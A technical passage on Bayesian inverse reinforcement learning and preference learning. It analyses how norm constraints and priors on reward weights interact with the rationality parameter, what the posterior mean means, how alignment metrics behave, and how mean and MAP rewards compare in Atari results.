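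A uniform prior over the ball says something about length as well as direction. The volume within radius r of the centre is proportional to r^k, so the length of w is below r with probability r^k and has density k r^(k−1). The mean length is

E‖w‖₂ = ∫₀¹ r · k r^(k−1) dr = k/(k+1).

Under a uniform prior on the unit ball, the mean vector length with two features is 2/3, and a quarter of the prior probability lies on vectors shorter than 1/2. With eight features the mean length is 0.89, and only one draw in 256 is that short. At 64 features the mean length is 0.985, so the prior is almost the same as a uniform prior on the sphere. The posterior can still put more weight on shorter vectors, because length acts as a noise parameter in the Bradley–Terry model.

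### Cutting the sphere with error-free answers

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* represents the learner's belief as a set of particles, which are unit vectors with probabilities attached. Each error-free answer rules out half of the sphere, so if the prior is uniform and every answer is error-free, the posterior is uniform over the region that remains.

A cut that removes a fraction V of the remaining belief gives −log₂(1 − V) bits. Removing half gives one bit, and removing three quarters gives two. Bits add up across comparisons because the surviving fractions multiply. In the running example, a preference for A leaves the half circle from about −156° to 24°. Suppose a second answer shows that the first feature has a positive weight. Only the directions from −90° to 24° remain, which is 64% of the previous arc and 32% of the full circle. The second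 answer therefore gives 0.65 bits.

A learner that chooses its own questions cannot average more than one bit per answer. If one answer would keep a fraction m of the belief, the learner expects that answer with probability m, and the expected gain is

−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m),

which peaks at one bit when m = 1/2. A teacher who knows the true weights can do better by choosing a comparison whose answer removes more than half. The required number of bits grows in proportion to the number of features, because the directions within a fixed angle of the true weights occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the sphere. In simulations with 10 to 30 features, a learner choosing its own questions needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature to reach a fixed level of alignment with the true weights, and an ideal teacher needed about 0.8.

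The simulated learner reduced the probability of particles on the wrong side of each cut instead of removing them. Exact cuts would soon have exhausted a fixed set of particles. The simulation with ten features used 2,500 particles, and only about one would have remained after eleven answers that each gave one bit of information.

### Uniform priors that disagree about direction

All these methods start from a uniform prior or something close to it, but a uniform prior on the L1 sphere favours some directions over others. The Laplace recipe shows by how much. Write a draw as x = ru, where u is a unit vector in the L2 sense and r is the distance from the origin. Adding up the density along the ray through u gives

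p(u) ∝ ∫₀^∞ r^(k−1) exp(−r‖u‖₁) dr = (k−1)! / ‖u‖₁^k.

The density of a direction is therefore proportional to ‖u‖₁^(−k). For Gaussian draws, the corresponding integral contains exp(−r²/2) and does not depend on u, so the draws favour no direction on the L2 sphere.

The norm ‖u‖₁ is 1 along an axis, where only one feature matters, and √k along a diagonal, where all k features matter equally and each entry of u has size 1/√k. The density is therefore k^(k/2) times as high along an axis as along a diagonal, a factor of 2 with two features and 4,096 with eight.

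| Uniform prior on | Density of direction u | Axis density ÷ diagonal density, 8 features | Euclidean length of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 sphere | constant | 1 | always 1 |
| L2 ball | constant | 1 | k/(k+1) on average |
| L1 sphere | proportional to ‖u‖₁^(−k) | 4,096 | 1/‖u‖₁, from 1/√k to 1 |

With two features, the L1 and L2 priors differ only mildly. The L1 prior puts 30% of its probability within 10° of an axis, compared with 22% for the L2 prior, and its density over directions is 1.96 times as high near w1 = (1, 0) as near w2 = (0.6, 0.8). With eight features, the L1 prior favors an axis over a diagonal direction so strongly that offsetting it would take twelve answers, each twice as probable under the diagonal as under the axis.

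However, the factor of 4,096 compares the extremes of ‖u‖₁, which ranges from 1 to 2.83 with eight features, and few draws come near either extreme. A typical draw has ‖u‖₁ of about 2.1 on the L1 sphere and about 2.3 on the L2 sphere, and the L1 prior's density differs only by a factor of about two between those values. The choice of prior should therefore matter most when the true weights are unusually concentrated on a few features or unusually even, and when there are few data.

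A prior that favors the feature axes can be reasonable when a designer has chosen the features by hand. In a grid where each feature marks one type of terrain, an axis direction describes a person who cares about only one type, and people may well care about only a few. The case is weaker for features learned by a neural network, because a single output may be no more natural a direction than a mixture of several. The uniform prior on the L2 sphere or ball suits learned features better because it does not change when the feature axes are rotated.

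Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports using flat priors in all the experiments on performance bounds and leaves the effect of strong priors to future work. But a flat prior on the L1 sphere favors some directions over others, and this bias grows with every added feature. Brown and Niekum's grid experiments could not show whether the bias does harm, because they also drew the true weights at random from the L1 sphere, so the prior matched the distribution of the true weights.

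## What a fixed length assumes about noise in the human's choices

A constraint on the length of w affects the likelihood as well as the prior. The softmax and Bradley–Terry likelihoods depend on w only through the product βw, where β is the rationality parameter. A learner that fixes the length of w and picks a value for β therefore assumes a particular level of noise in the person's choices.

### Length and reliability appear only as a product

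In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves β w·Φ(τ) as it was. The same holds for the softmax likelihood, because multiplying the weights by c multiplies every optimal action value by c:

β Q*(s, a; w) = (β/c) Q*(s, a; cw).

In the running example, a person with weights w1 = (1, 0) and β = 1 has a 73% chance of preferring A to B, and so does a person with weights (10, 0) and β = 0.1. No amount of data can tell them apart. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers what players want in competitive games, gives the intuition that a highly rational player with little at stake behaves like an irrational player with a lot at stake. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), any claim about the "right" temperature (the inverse of β) therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

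Fixing the length of w does resolve the ambiguity, provided that β stays free. Write v = βw. If the comparisons differ in enough features to span the whole weight space, sufficient data determine v, and on the L2 sphere the two parts are

β = ‖v‖₂ and w = v/‖v‖₂.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses the simplex in the same way, dividing v by the sum of its entries, to infer the temperature instead of assuming it. Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, also split a fitted coefficient vector into a unit direction and a length, and the length acts as the sharpness of their preference model. But that length comes from a fit that penalizes large coefficients, so it depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

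Brown and colleagues instead fix β as well as the length, using β = 1 for Bayesian REX on Atari and β = 50 in small gridworlds. These values can imply similar reliability because β multiplies returns of very different sizes. In the Atari game Beam Rider, the average predicted returns of the two weakest test policies differ by 5.6. With that difference and β = 1, a person would pick the better policy 99.6% of the time. In a gridworld with β = 50, a difference of 0.1 gives 99.3%. The Atari comparisons contained no human noise, since Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true game scores.

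The choice of norm also affects how reliable the learner assumes a person's choices are. Suppose β = 1 and the learner moves from the L2 sphere to the L1 sphere. The vector w2 = (0.6, 0.8) shrinks by a factor of 1.4, so a person with that direction now picks A with probability 0.30 instead of 0.24. After one answer in favour of A, the probability of w1 is 0.71 rather than 0.75, even though the two candidate directions and their prior probabilities have not changed. In general, with a fixed β on the L1 sphere, the learner assumes that people who care about a single feature choose more reliably than people who care about many, when both have weights of equal Euclidean length.

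### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Bıyık and Sadigh justify using the ball by saying that w and cw produce the same preferences. This is true for a person who never errs, whose answer depends only on the sign of w·ψ, where ψ is again the difference in feature totals. But it is false under the logistic model they use for the answers. With β = 1, the person picks A 24% of the time under w2 but only about once in 100,000 answers under 10·w2.

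When β is known, noisy choices carry information about the reward's scale that perfect choices lack. Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a softmax demonstrator with a given β determines the reward up to potential shaping and moving reward among an action's possible next states, so rescaling the reward would change the policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that this is because the softmax policy and the optimal advantages (how much worse each action is than the best one) can each be computed from the other. For example, a person with β = 1 who prefers A to B 73% of the time must value A above B by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

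In their appendix, Brown and colleagues state that the ranking likelihood is "invariant to affine transformations of the rewards", meaning changes from R to aR + b with a > 0. This is not true in general, because rescaling the reward while β stays fixed changes the likelihood. Their sampler never rescales the reward this way, since all its weight vectors have length one.

Second, adding a constant b to the reward at every step changes the difference in return between two trajectories of T₁ and T₂ steps by b(T₁ − T₂), which is zero only if they have the same length. The four Beam Rider test policies average between 1,373 and 2,965 steps per run. Adding just 0.01 per step would raise the longest-running policy's return by 15.9 relative to the shortest-running one's, and multiply the odds of preferring it by about 8 million.

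An added constant does cancel in the training loss when a model gives one reward to a whole response, as noted in *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models for language models. The framework adds a penalty that centres the rewards around zero, because otherwise the members of an ensemble can differ by arbitrary constants, which exaggerates the estimated uncertainty.

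Brown and colleagues use the invariance claim to justify a prior that rules out every weight vector under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. They argue that this prior only shifts the range of returns, but in the running example it also excludes most of the directions that fit the preference. An error-free preference for A leaves half of the circle, and requiring B to have a non-negative return cuts that to the directions from −32° to 24°, which is 31% of the half. The direction (0, −1) fits the preference, with returns of −1 for A and −3.2 for B, but the prior excludes it. The learner cannot compensate by shifting the returns, because no available weight vector adds the same constant to both.

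### One comparison on a circle

With two features, it is easy to see how much the assumed noise matters. Let w be uniform on the unit circle before the person answers, and let θ be the angle between w and ψ, where ψ now points from the rejected option to the preferred one. The likelihood of the answer is

1/(1 + exp(−s cos θ)), with s = β‖ψ‖₂.

Opposite directions have likelihoods that sum to one, so the average over the circle is 1/2 for every s. By symmetry, the posterior mean points along ψ, and its length is

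(1/π) ∫ cos θ / (1 + exp(−s cos θ)) dθ,

with the integral running once around the circle.

| s | Posterior probability that w·ψ is positive | Length of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 2.42 (A preferred to B, β = 1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| error-free limit | 1 | 2/π, about 0.64 |

The same answer leaves a posterior that is nearly uniform over the whole circle at s = 1 and nearly uniform over only half of it at s = 10. When s is above 10, the exact value of β hardly matters for a single answer, because even a perfect answer rules out only half of the directions.

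The assumed β matters much more when answers conflict. Suppose a person compares A and B ten times and prefers A seven times, close to the 73% expected from someone with weights w1 and β = 1. The likelihood is highest where the model also predicts 70%, which requires β w·ψ = ln(7/3), or 0.85. With β = 1, the best-fitting unit vectors lie 69° on either side of ψ, at about 4° and −135° from the first axis. The first is close to the true direction, 0°. If β is set to 10 instead, w·ψ has to be ten times smaller, so the best-fitting vectors move to 22° and −154°. Because w cannot be shortened to account for the noise, it has to turn until the two options have almost equal reward. The fitted w then gives weight to the second feature, although the person ignores it.

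Asking a wider range of questions can remove this error. If the differences ψ point evenly in all directions and there are many answers, the most probable direction is correct for any positive β. Rotating w then changes the log-likelihood only through β w·M, and M, the sum of the differences in favour of the chosen options, points along the true weights. The assumed β still controls the posterior's width. Setting it ten times too high narrows the posterior about as much as collecting ten times as many answers, so the learner becomes overconfident even when its best guess is right.

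### Letting the data shorten the weights

On the L2 ball, the length of w can represent the human's reliability, β, but only up to one. Bıyık and Sadigh's logistic model has no separate β, so a weight vector of length r in direction u predicts the same answers as the unit vector u with β = r. The learner can therefore infer any β from zero to one. For example, if the features of two trajectories differ by a vector of length one, the model assumes that a person picks the better option at most 73% of the time.

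Repeated answers give information about r, but a single answer does not, because the likelihood averages 1/2 over the directions at every radius. Suppose a question has s = 10 for unit vectors and the person answers it once each way. Averaged over directions, this pair of answers has probability 0.03 at r = 1 and 0.22 at r = 0.1, so it favours the shorter vectors by about seven to one. Two matching answers favour the longer ones by 1.7 to one. The uniform prior also favours r near 1, more strongly when there are more features. Bıyık and Sadigh measure success by the cosine between the true weights and the estimate, which ignores length, so their experiments do not test whether r is a good estimate of reliability.

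A Gaussian prior allows the weight vector to have any length. In the Bayesian linear model that *RewardUQ* includes, a language model turns each prompt and response into a feature vector, and the weights have the prior N(0, λ⁻¹I), with no separate β. The most probable weights minimize the usual preference loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂². If the answers are consistent, lengthening the vector keeps raising the likelihood, but the most probable weights stop at the length where the penalty begins to outweigh the gain.

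The table compares the priors for the person who prefers A in seven out of ten answers. The Gaussian prior has λ = 1.

| Prior on w | Most probable w |
|---|---|
| Uniform on L2 sphere, β = 1 | length 1, at 69° to ψ on either side |
| Uniform on L2 sphere, β = 10 | length 1, at 88° to ψ on either side |
| Uniform on L2 ball, β = 1 | any vector with w·ψ = 0.85, with lengths from 0.35 to 1 |
| Gaussian, β = 1 | length 0.32, along ψ |

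If all ten answers had favoured A, the Gaussian solution would still point along ψ, but its length would be 1.22. The conflicting answers shorten the vector without changing its direction. The Gaussian estimate of direction is not always better, however, because repeating one question gives no information about the component of w perpendicular to ψ, and the Gaussian prior sets that component to zero. The true w1, for example, lies 66° from ψ.

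*RewardUQ* approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. In the exact version, comparisons that the model predicts to be nearly tied contribute the most information, and longer weight vectors produce fewer near-ties. To keep computation manageable, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and gives every comparison equal weight. The length of w, which reflects the model's estimate of the person's reliability, then affects the model's predictions but not the width of the approximate posterior over the weights.

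Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, put a Gaussian prior on reward weights to learn from several experts' demonstrations. Their sampler groups the demonstrations and infers one weight vector per group, with β fixed at 5. Fixing β does not fix the noise in the experts' choices, because the lengths of the weight vectors can vary. With 16 features and the prior N(0, I), a typical weight vector has a length of about 4, which gives the same choice noise as a unit vector in the same direction with β near 20.

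The weights are scaled to unit length only when measuring error. In the experiment with two kinds of expert, the sampler sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly, but the average distance between the true and recovered weights was 1.355. Two perpendicular unit vectors are 1.414 apart, so by this measure the recovered directions barely resembled the true ones. Leaving the length free lets the model adapt to noise, but the features and demonstrations still have to identify the direction.

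### When the temperature is known

Some recent work fixes the temperature instead of the length. The temperature and the scale of the reward cannot be identified separately, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature to one and measures rewards in the resulting units. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does the same. Both papers assume that the demonstrator chooses by softmax and expects to keep doing so, whereas the likelihood introduced earlier assumes optimal actions after the current one.

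Under this model, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. With a reward r(s, a) that may depend on the action, every other explanation has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + h(s) − γ E[h(s′) | s, a],

where h is any function of the state. This is potential shaping, up to the sign of h, so log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. For a single choice between A and B made with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, the log-probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31. They differ by 1, which is exactly the difference in return under w1.

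This paper also "normalizes" the reward, but in a different sense. It requires a chosen average of the rewards at each state to equal a known number, for instance by giving a "do nothing" action a reward of zero. This selects one h but doesn't change the scale, which the temperature has already fixed. If a designer knows β in the units of the reward, the data determine the length of w, and requiring that length to be one can contradict the data. Fixing both β and the length is harmless only if the assumed β matches the person's reliability on the chosen scale.

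### Noisy demonstrations in a gridworld

Brown and Niekum tested what happens when the assumed reliability is wrong. They used 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight kinds of terrain, and a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. For several values of c, their name for β, they sampled weights from the L1 sphere and computed an upper bound on a policy's regret. The bound was the 0.95 value at risk (the level that regret stays below with 95% posterior probability) plus a margin for the limited number of samples. They counted a bound as accurate if it was at least as large as the true regret.

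For c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. Larger values of c tightened them further, but at c = 50 they often fell below the true regret. Brown and Niekum explain that the learner then treats the demonstrations as optimal and overfits to the noise. Earlier work had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, and Brown and Niekum used 100 when the demonstrations were perfect.

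No value of c describes this demonstrator exactly. If the random action is equally likely to be any of the four, and only one action is optimal, the demonstrator takes the optimal action 17 times as often as any particular alternative, however bad the mistake is. The softmax model predicts odds of 17 to 1 only where the two actions differ in value by 2.83/c, which is 0.28 at c = 10. At c = 50, the same difference gives odds of over a million to one, so under the model a single random action can be strong evidence against the true reward.

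The L1 constraint may also contribute to the low estimates of regret. As in Abbeel and Ng's grid, each cell has exactly one active feature. With two kinds of terrain, the weights (0.55, 0.45) give the same rewards as (0.1, 0) plus a constant 0.45 in every cell. At c = 50 they therefore predict the same behaviour as (1, 0) at c = 5, although both vectors lie on the L1 sphere. If c overstates the human's reliability, the sampler can fit the human's mistakes by moving towards rewards that are nearly equal everywhere. This move also makes policies look safer than they are, because every regret under (0.55, 0.45) is a tenth of its value under (1, 0).

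Brown and Niekum leave the tuning of c to future work. They mention an existing method that learns c from many demonstrations of differing quality, and ask whether a similar method could work with only a few. A single value may also be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard reward learning from human feedback uses one fixed β for the overall noise, and proposes adjusting it so that answers likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less.

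## What the posterior mean of unit-length weights represents

Sampling gives a learner thousands of weight vectors, but training a policy usually requires just one. A common choice is the posterior mean, which is the average of the samples. For example, in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) ask people to show with a slider how much they prefer one robot path to another, and their algorithm returns the posterior mean as its estimate of the weights. When all the samples have length one, their mean is normally shorter than one, so its direction and length have separate meanings.

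### The direction and length of the mean

In the running example, suppose w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0.6, 0.8) are equally likely. Their mean is w̄ = (0.8, 0.4), which lies halfway along the straight line between them and therefore inside the unit circle. Its length is √0.8, or about 0.89. For any posterior on the L2 sphere,

‖w̄‖₂² = E[w·w′],

where w and w′ are two independent draws from the posterior. Since w·w′ is a cosine, the mean cannot be longer than one, and it reaches one only if all the draws are the same vector. In the example, two draws are identical half of the time and otherwise have a cosine of 0.6, which averages to 0.8.

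To see what the direction means, take any unit vector u and ask how well it agrees with the posterior. Its expected cosine similarity to a sampled weight vector is

E[u·w] = u·w̄ = ‖w̄‖₂ × (cosine of the angle between u and w̄).

The average of u·w over the samples is u·w̄, which is largest when the unit vector u points along w̄, and the largest value is ‖w̄‖₂. The mean direction w̄/‖w̄‖₂ is therefore the direction that agrees best with the samples on average, and the mean length ‖w̄‖₂ measures how well it agrees. Beran (2025), in *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres*, expresses the same fact in terms of distance. Since ‖w − u‖₂² = 2 − 2u·w for unit vectors, the mean direction also minimizes the expected squared distance to the samples. The minimum is 2(1 − ‖w̄‖₂), which Beran calls the directional dispersion. It is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for a uniform distribution on the sphere, and 0.21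 in the example.

The learner has to average the vectors rather than their angles. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, gives the example of two compass headings, 1° and 359°, which both point almost due north. Averaging the angles gives 180°, or due south, whereas averaging the vectors gives a vector that points north.

On the L1 sphere, the L1 length of the mean is a much poorer measure of agreement. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their mean, (0.5, 0.5), still has an L1 length of one. Averaging reduces the L1 length only when samples disagree about the sign of a weight. If they agree about every sign, the L1 length of the mean is exactly one, however much the ratios between weights vary. This is always the case on the simplex, where no weight is negative.

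### How the mean length depends on the spread

The best-known bell-shaped distribution on the sphere is the von Mises–Fisher distribution. Its density is

f(w) ∝ exp(κ m·w),

where the unit vector m is the mean direction and κ ≥ 0 is the concentration. At κ = 0 the distribution is uniform, and as κ grows it gathers around m. Because ‖w − m‖₂² = 2 − 2m·w, the same density results from taking a Gaussian centred on m, with variance 1/κ in every direction, and keeping only the points on the sphere.

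Kitagawa and Rowley (2022), in *The f-divergence of a von Mises-Fisher distribution from some reference distributions*, give the mean as ρm, where ρ is the mean length. With k features, ρ is a ratio of two modified Bessel functions, I_{k/2}(κ)/I_{k/2−1}(κ). In three dimensions it has a simple form. If w is uniform on an ordinary sphere, its component t along m is uniform between −1 and 1, so under the von Mises–Fisher distribution the density of t is proportional to exp(κt). Averaging t gives

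ρ = ∫ t exp(κt) dt / ∫ exp(κt) dt = coth κ − 1/κ,

with both integrals running from −1 to 1. At κ = 5 this is 0.80.

Economists face the same problem of undetermined length when they infer utility from choices. Kitagawa and Rowley note that it is common to fix the Euclidean length of the utility coefficients at one, and they recommend the von Mises–Fisher distribution as a convenient prior. Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, use this distribution to describe variation between people instead of uncertainty about one person. Each customer has their own unit-length utility vector and buys the best bundle they can afford, and the learner infers m and κ from the purchases.

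A posterior need not have this rounded shape. After one error-free comparison and a uniform prior, the posterior is uniform over half of the sphere. Its mean points straight at the centre of that half, and the mean length is the average absolute value of one coordinate of a random unit vector:

ρ = Γ(k/2) / (√π Γ((k+1)/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function. For large k this is close to 0.8/√k.

| Features | Mean length, half-sphere | Mean length, von Mises–Fisher with κ = 5 | κ needed for a mean length of 0.8 |
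|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.08 | about 140 |

One perfect answer rules out half of the directions in every row, but with 64 features the posterior mean has a length of only 0.10. A typical remaining vector is about 84° from the mean direction, because nearly all of a high-dimensional half-sphere lies close to its edge. The same κ also represents very different beliefs in different dimensions, so κ is hard to compare across problems.

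The mean lengthens slowly as answers accumulate. Suppose there are 64 features and each new error-free comparison tests a direction orthogonal to all earlier ones. Each answer then settles the sign of one more component of w. Each settled component has an average size of 0.10, while the others still average zero, so the mean length after j answers is 0.10 × √j. This is 0.40 after 16 answers and 0.80 after 64. After 64 answers, only 1/2⁶⁴ of the sphere remains, but a typical sample is still about 37° from the mean direction.

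### Posteriors with opposite peaks

If w and −w are equally likely, their mean is zero and has no direction. The two-peaked posterior described earlier, for a person who answers the same question once each way, is an example. Kulkarni advises against software silently reporting a direction in such cases.

A nearly even split is more dangerous in practice because the calculation still returns a direction. Suppose 51% of the posterior sits at w and 49% at −w. The mean then points along w, but its length is only 0.02. If the learner estimates the mean from 80 independent draws, most of them will be −w in about four runs out of ten, and the estimated reward will then reverse the ranking of every pair of policies. Even the correct direction describes barely half of the posterior. The mean's short length is the only warning of this, and many programs remove it by dividing the mean by its length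 before using it.

Two tight, opposite clusters of equal weight have a mean of zero, as does a uniform distribution, so the length of the mean cannot distinguish them. The average of the matrices wwᵀ can, because its largest eigenvalue is close to 1 for the two clusters and 1/k for the uniform distribution. Beran and Kulkarni use this matrix for data such as the orientation of fibres, where a vector and its negative describe the same thing. For rewards, they describe opposite preferences, so the matrix is useful as a check but its leading eigenvector cannot replace the mean.

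The mean can fall in an unlikely direction even when the posterior's peaks are not exactly opposite. Take the person who prefers A to B in seven out of ten answers, with a uniform prior on the circle and β = 1. The posterior peaks at about 4° and −135°, and the mean points between them, at −66°, where the density is about a seventh of its height at the peaks. That direction is a poor guess about what the person wants, but it can still be a sensible basis for choosing a policy, for a reason that doesn't depend on the shape of the posterior.

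### The policy that does best on average

Suppose the learner has to commit to one policy before it finds out anything more about the weights. Since the return is linear in w,

E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π) = w̄·μ(π).

The left-hand side is the policy's expected return over the posterior, and the right-hand side is its return under the mean reward. The policy that is best for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected return over the posterior. It also has the lowest expected regret, because the optimal return for each w, averaged over the posterior, does not depend on π.

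With the mean (0.8, 0.4), policy A has a return of 0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 and policy B has a return of 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 2.88, so the learner picks B. Computing each policy's returns under w1 and w2 and then averaging them gives the same two figures. The length of w̄ does not affect the choice unless it is zero, in which case every policy has an expected return of zero and they all tie.

Brown and colleagues compute a policy's return under every sampled weight vector at once by multiplying the matrix of samples by the policy's feature expectations. The average return needs only one dot product, between the mean weight vector w̄ and the feature expectations.

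The mean reward is enough to choose the right policy, but it understates expected regret. Under w̄, A's regret is 2.88 − 2.8 = 0.08, but its expected regret is 0.58, the average of 0 under w1 and 1.16 under w2. The difference of 0.5 is what the learner would gain on average by finding out which weights are true before choosing a policy. No single policy can achieve this gain, so a calculation that uses only the mean reward omits it.

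The policy that is best on average over the posterior may also perform poorly when the posterior is wide. Brown and colleagues tested policies trained on the mean reward in 100 random 6-by-6 gridworlds with four features, where the learner saw random runs ranked by their true return. Average regret was 1.78 with two ranked runs (a single comparison), 0.42 with five, and 0.019 with ten.

### Why the choice of norm affects the average

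The mean depends on each candidate's length. The L2 sphere gives w1 and w2 the same Euclidean length, so each counts in proportion to its probability. On the L1 sphere, w2 shrinks to (3/7, 4/7), and with equal probabilities the mean becomes (0.714, 0.286). A now has an expected return of 2.43 and B has 2.34, so the learner picks A, even though the candidate directions and their probabilities have not changed.

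| Constraint | Mean weights | Expected return of A | Expected return of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 sphere | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.80 | 2.88 | B |
| L1 sphere | (0.714, 0.286) | 2.43 | 2.34 | A |

If candidate i has probability pᵢ and we multiply its weights by aᵢ, the mean becomes Σ pᵢaᵢwᵢ. Length and probability enter only as a product, so doubling a candidate's length affects the choice in the same way as doubling its probability relative to the others. Moving from L2 to L1 normalization divides w2 by 1.4, which affects the choice in the same way as dividing its relative probability by 1.4.

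Evidence from the person can outweigh this effect. The learner prefers A once the probability of w1 exceeds 0.54 with L2 lengths, or 0.45 with L1 lengths, so the norm changes its choice only when the probability is between those values. With β = 1, a single answer in favour of A raises the probability of w1 to at least 0.71 under either norm, and both learners then choose A. The norm matters most when the posterior is split between rewards with different optimal policies, which may be usual with many features and few comparisons.

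Giving all the candidate weight vectors the same length assumes that the person has the same total amount at stake under each of them. Choices between A and B can't test this assumption by themselves, because a person with more at stake behaves like a more reliable one. The assumption is easier to see when the vectors belong to different people, as they do for Birge and colleagues. Under the L2 norm, a policy chosen for the mean of their customers' utility vectors would give every customer equal influence, however much they cared about the products. Under the L1 norm, customers who cared about one product would have more influence than those who cared about several, and rescaling a feature would change each customer's influence again.

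On the L2 ball, the samples can also differ in length, and longer ones contribute more to the mean. If length represents how reliably the person answers, as in the logistic model of Bıyık and Sadigh, then a direction that fits the answers only if the person is assumed to answer noisily has short samples, so it contributes less to the mean than its probability suggests.

### Two ways to measure alignment

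Researchers who simulate a person know the true weights w*, so they can measure how much a learner has learned. Bıyık and Sadigh use the cosine similarity between w* and the posterior mean:

ρ* = w̄·w* / (‖w̄‖₂ ‖w*‖₂).

They suggest that a value close to one can serve as a test of convergence. Dividing by ‖w̄‖₂ removes the effect of the spread, however. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni prefer the expected alignment, which is the average cosine between w* and the samples. With unit vectors,

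φ* = E[w·w*] = w̄·w* = ‖w̄‖₂ × ρ*.

The expected alignment equals ρ* multiplied by the mean length. To explain their choice, Mirenzi and Admoni describe a single error-free comparison whose ψ, the difference in feature totals, points along w*. The remaining half-sphere is centred on w*, so ρ* is 1 after one answer. The expected alignment is only the half-sphere mean length from the earlier table, which is 0.10 with 64 features, and this reflects how little the learner knows. A teacher who knows w* might well choose such a comparison, so this problem can arise in practice in their setting.

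*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also scales each sampled weight vector to length one and then averages the cosine over the samples. Published alignment curves may therefore show either ρ* or φ*, and the ρ* curve can be far above the φ* curve for the same learner.

A learner that does not know w* cannot compute either measure. But if the posterior accurately describes its uncertainty, the expected value of ρ* is ‖w̄‖₂ and the expected value of φ* is ‖w̄‖₂². In the running example these are 0.89 and 0.80. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to choose questions. The method picks the question expected to make pairs of posterior samples agree most, under any measure of agreement the designer supplies. If that measure is the cosine between unit-length weights, the objective is the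 expected squared length of the posterior mean after the answer.

They argue, however, that similarity between weights is usually the wrong target, because it correlates poorly with how differently two rewards behave. Their measures instead compare predicted answers, rankings of trajectories, or rewards after removing differences that leave the optimal policy unchanged. In tests in new settings, choosing questions with these measures improved the learned rewards by up to 85% over a method that tries to identify all the weights.

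The two-policy example shows that cosine similarity can be a poor guide to performance. The mean (0.8, 0.4) has a cosine of 0.89 with both w1 and w2. With this estimate, the learner chooses B, which is the best policy if w2 is true but earns only two thirds of the best return if w1 is true. An estimate at 140° from the first axis has a cosine of only 0.05 with w2, but the learner still chooses B. For this reason, Wilde and colleagues report both the cosine and a relative reward, which is the true return of the policy chosen for the estimated weights divided by the best possible true return.

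A third option is to test predictions. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) keeps ρ* but notes that other researchers have found drawbacks in it. The paper adds the log-likelihood of held-out comparisons. Under the logistic model, this log-likelihood depends on the length of the weights as well as their direction, so it also penalizes an overconfident learner.

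Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations give some indirect evidence of how much a mean direction leaves out. Four teachers took turns, and none saw what the others had taught. In one version, the learner began each teacher's turn by reporting the half-sphere centred on its mean direction. This helped the teachers when there were 10 features, but with 20 or more they did no better than teachers who received no report. Reports chosen to correct what the teacher had missed helped at every number of features tested. The mean report fails partly because it doesn't account for what the teacher already believes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the posterior's spread.

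### Mean and MAP rewards in five Atari games

The main alternative to the mean is the MAP weight vector, the one with the highest posterior probability. Choosing it takes no account of the rest of the posterior or of how much reward a mistake would lose. If w1 has probability 0.51 and w2 has probability 0.49, the MAP reward is w1 and the learner picks A. On the L2 sphere, B still has the higher mean reward, because wrongly choosing A loses 1.16 in reward and wrongly choosing B loses 1.

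Brown and colleagues compared the two on five Atari games. For each game, they ran Bayesian REX on 12 ranked demonstrations, then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The agents had no access to the game score. The table gives average true scores over 30 plays, with standard deviations in brackets. It also includes T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single neural network reward to the same demonstrations. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the difference between the mean and MAP scores divided by its standard error.

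| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX | Mean minus MAP, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 (2,121) | 5,870 (1,905) | 3,336 | −0.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 (49) | 393 (64) | 221 | −0.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 (89) | 135 (25) | 587 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 (42) | 606 (38) | 747 | 13 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 (483) | 961 (392) | 1,033 | 1.4 |

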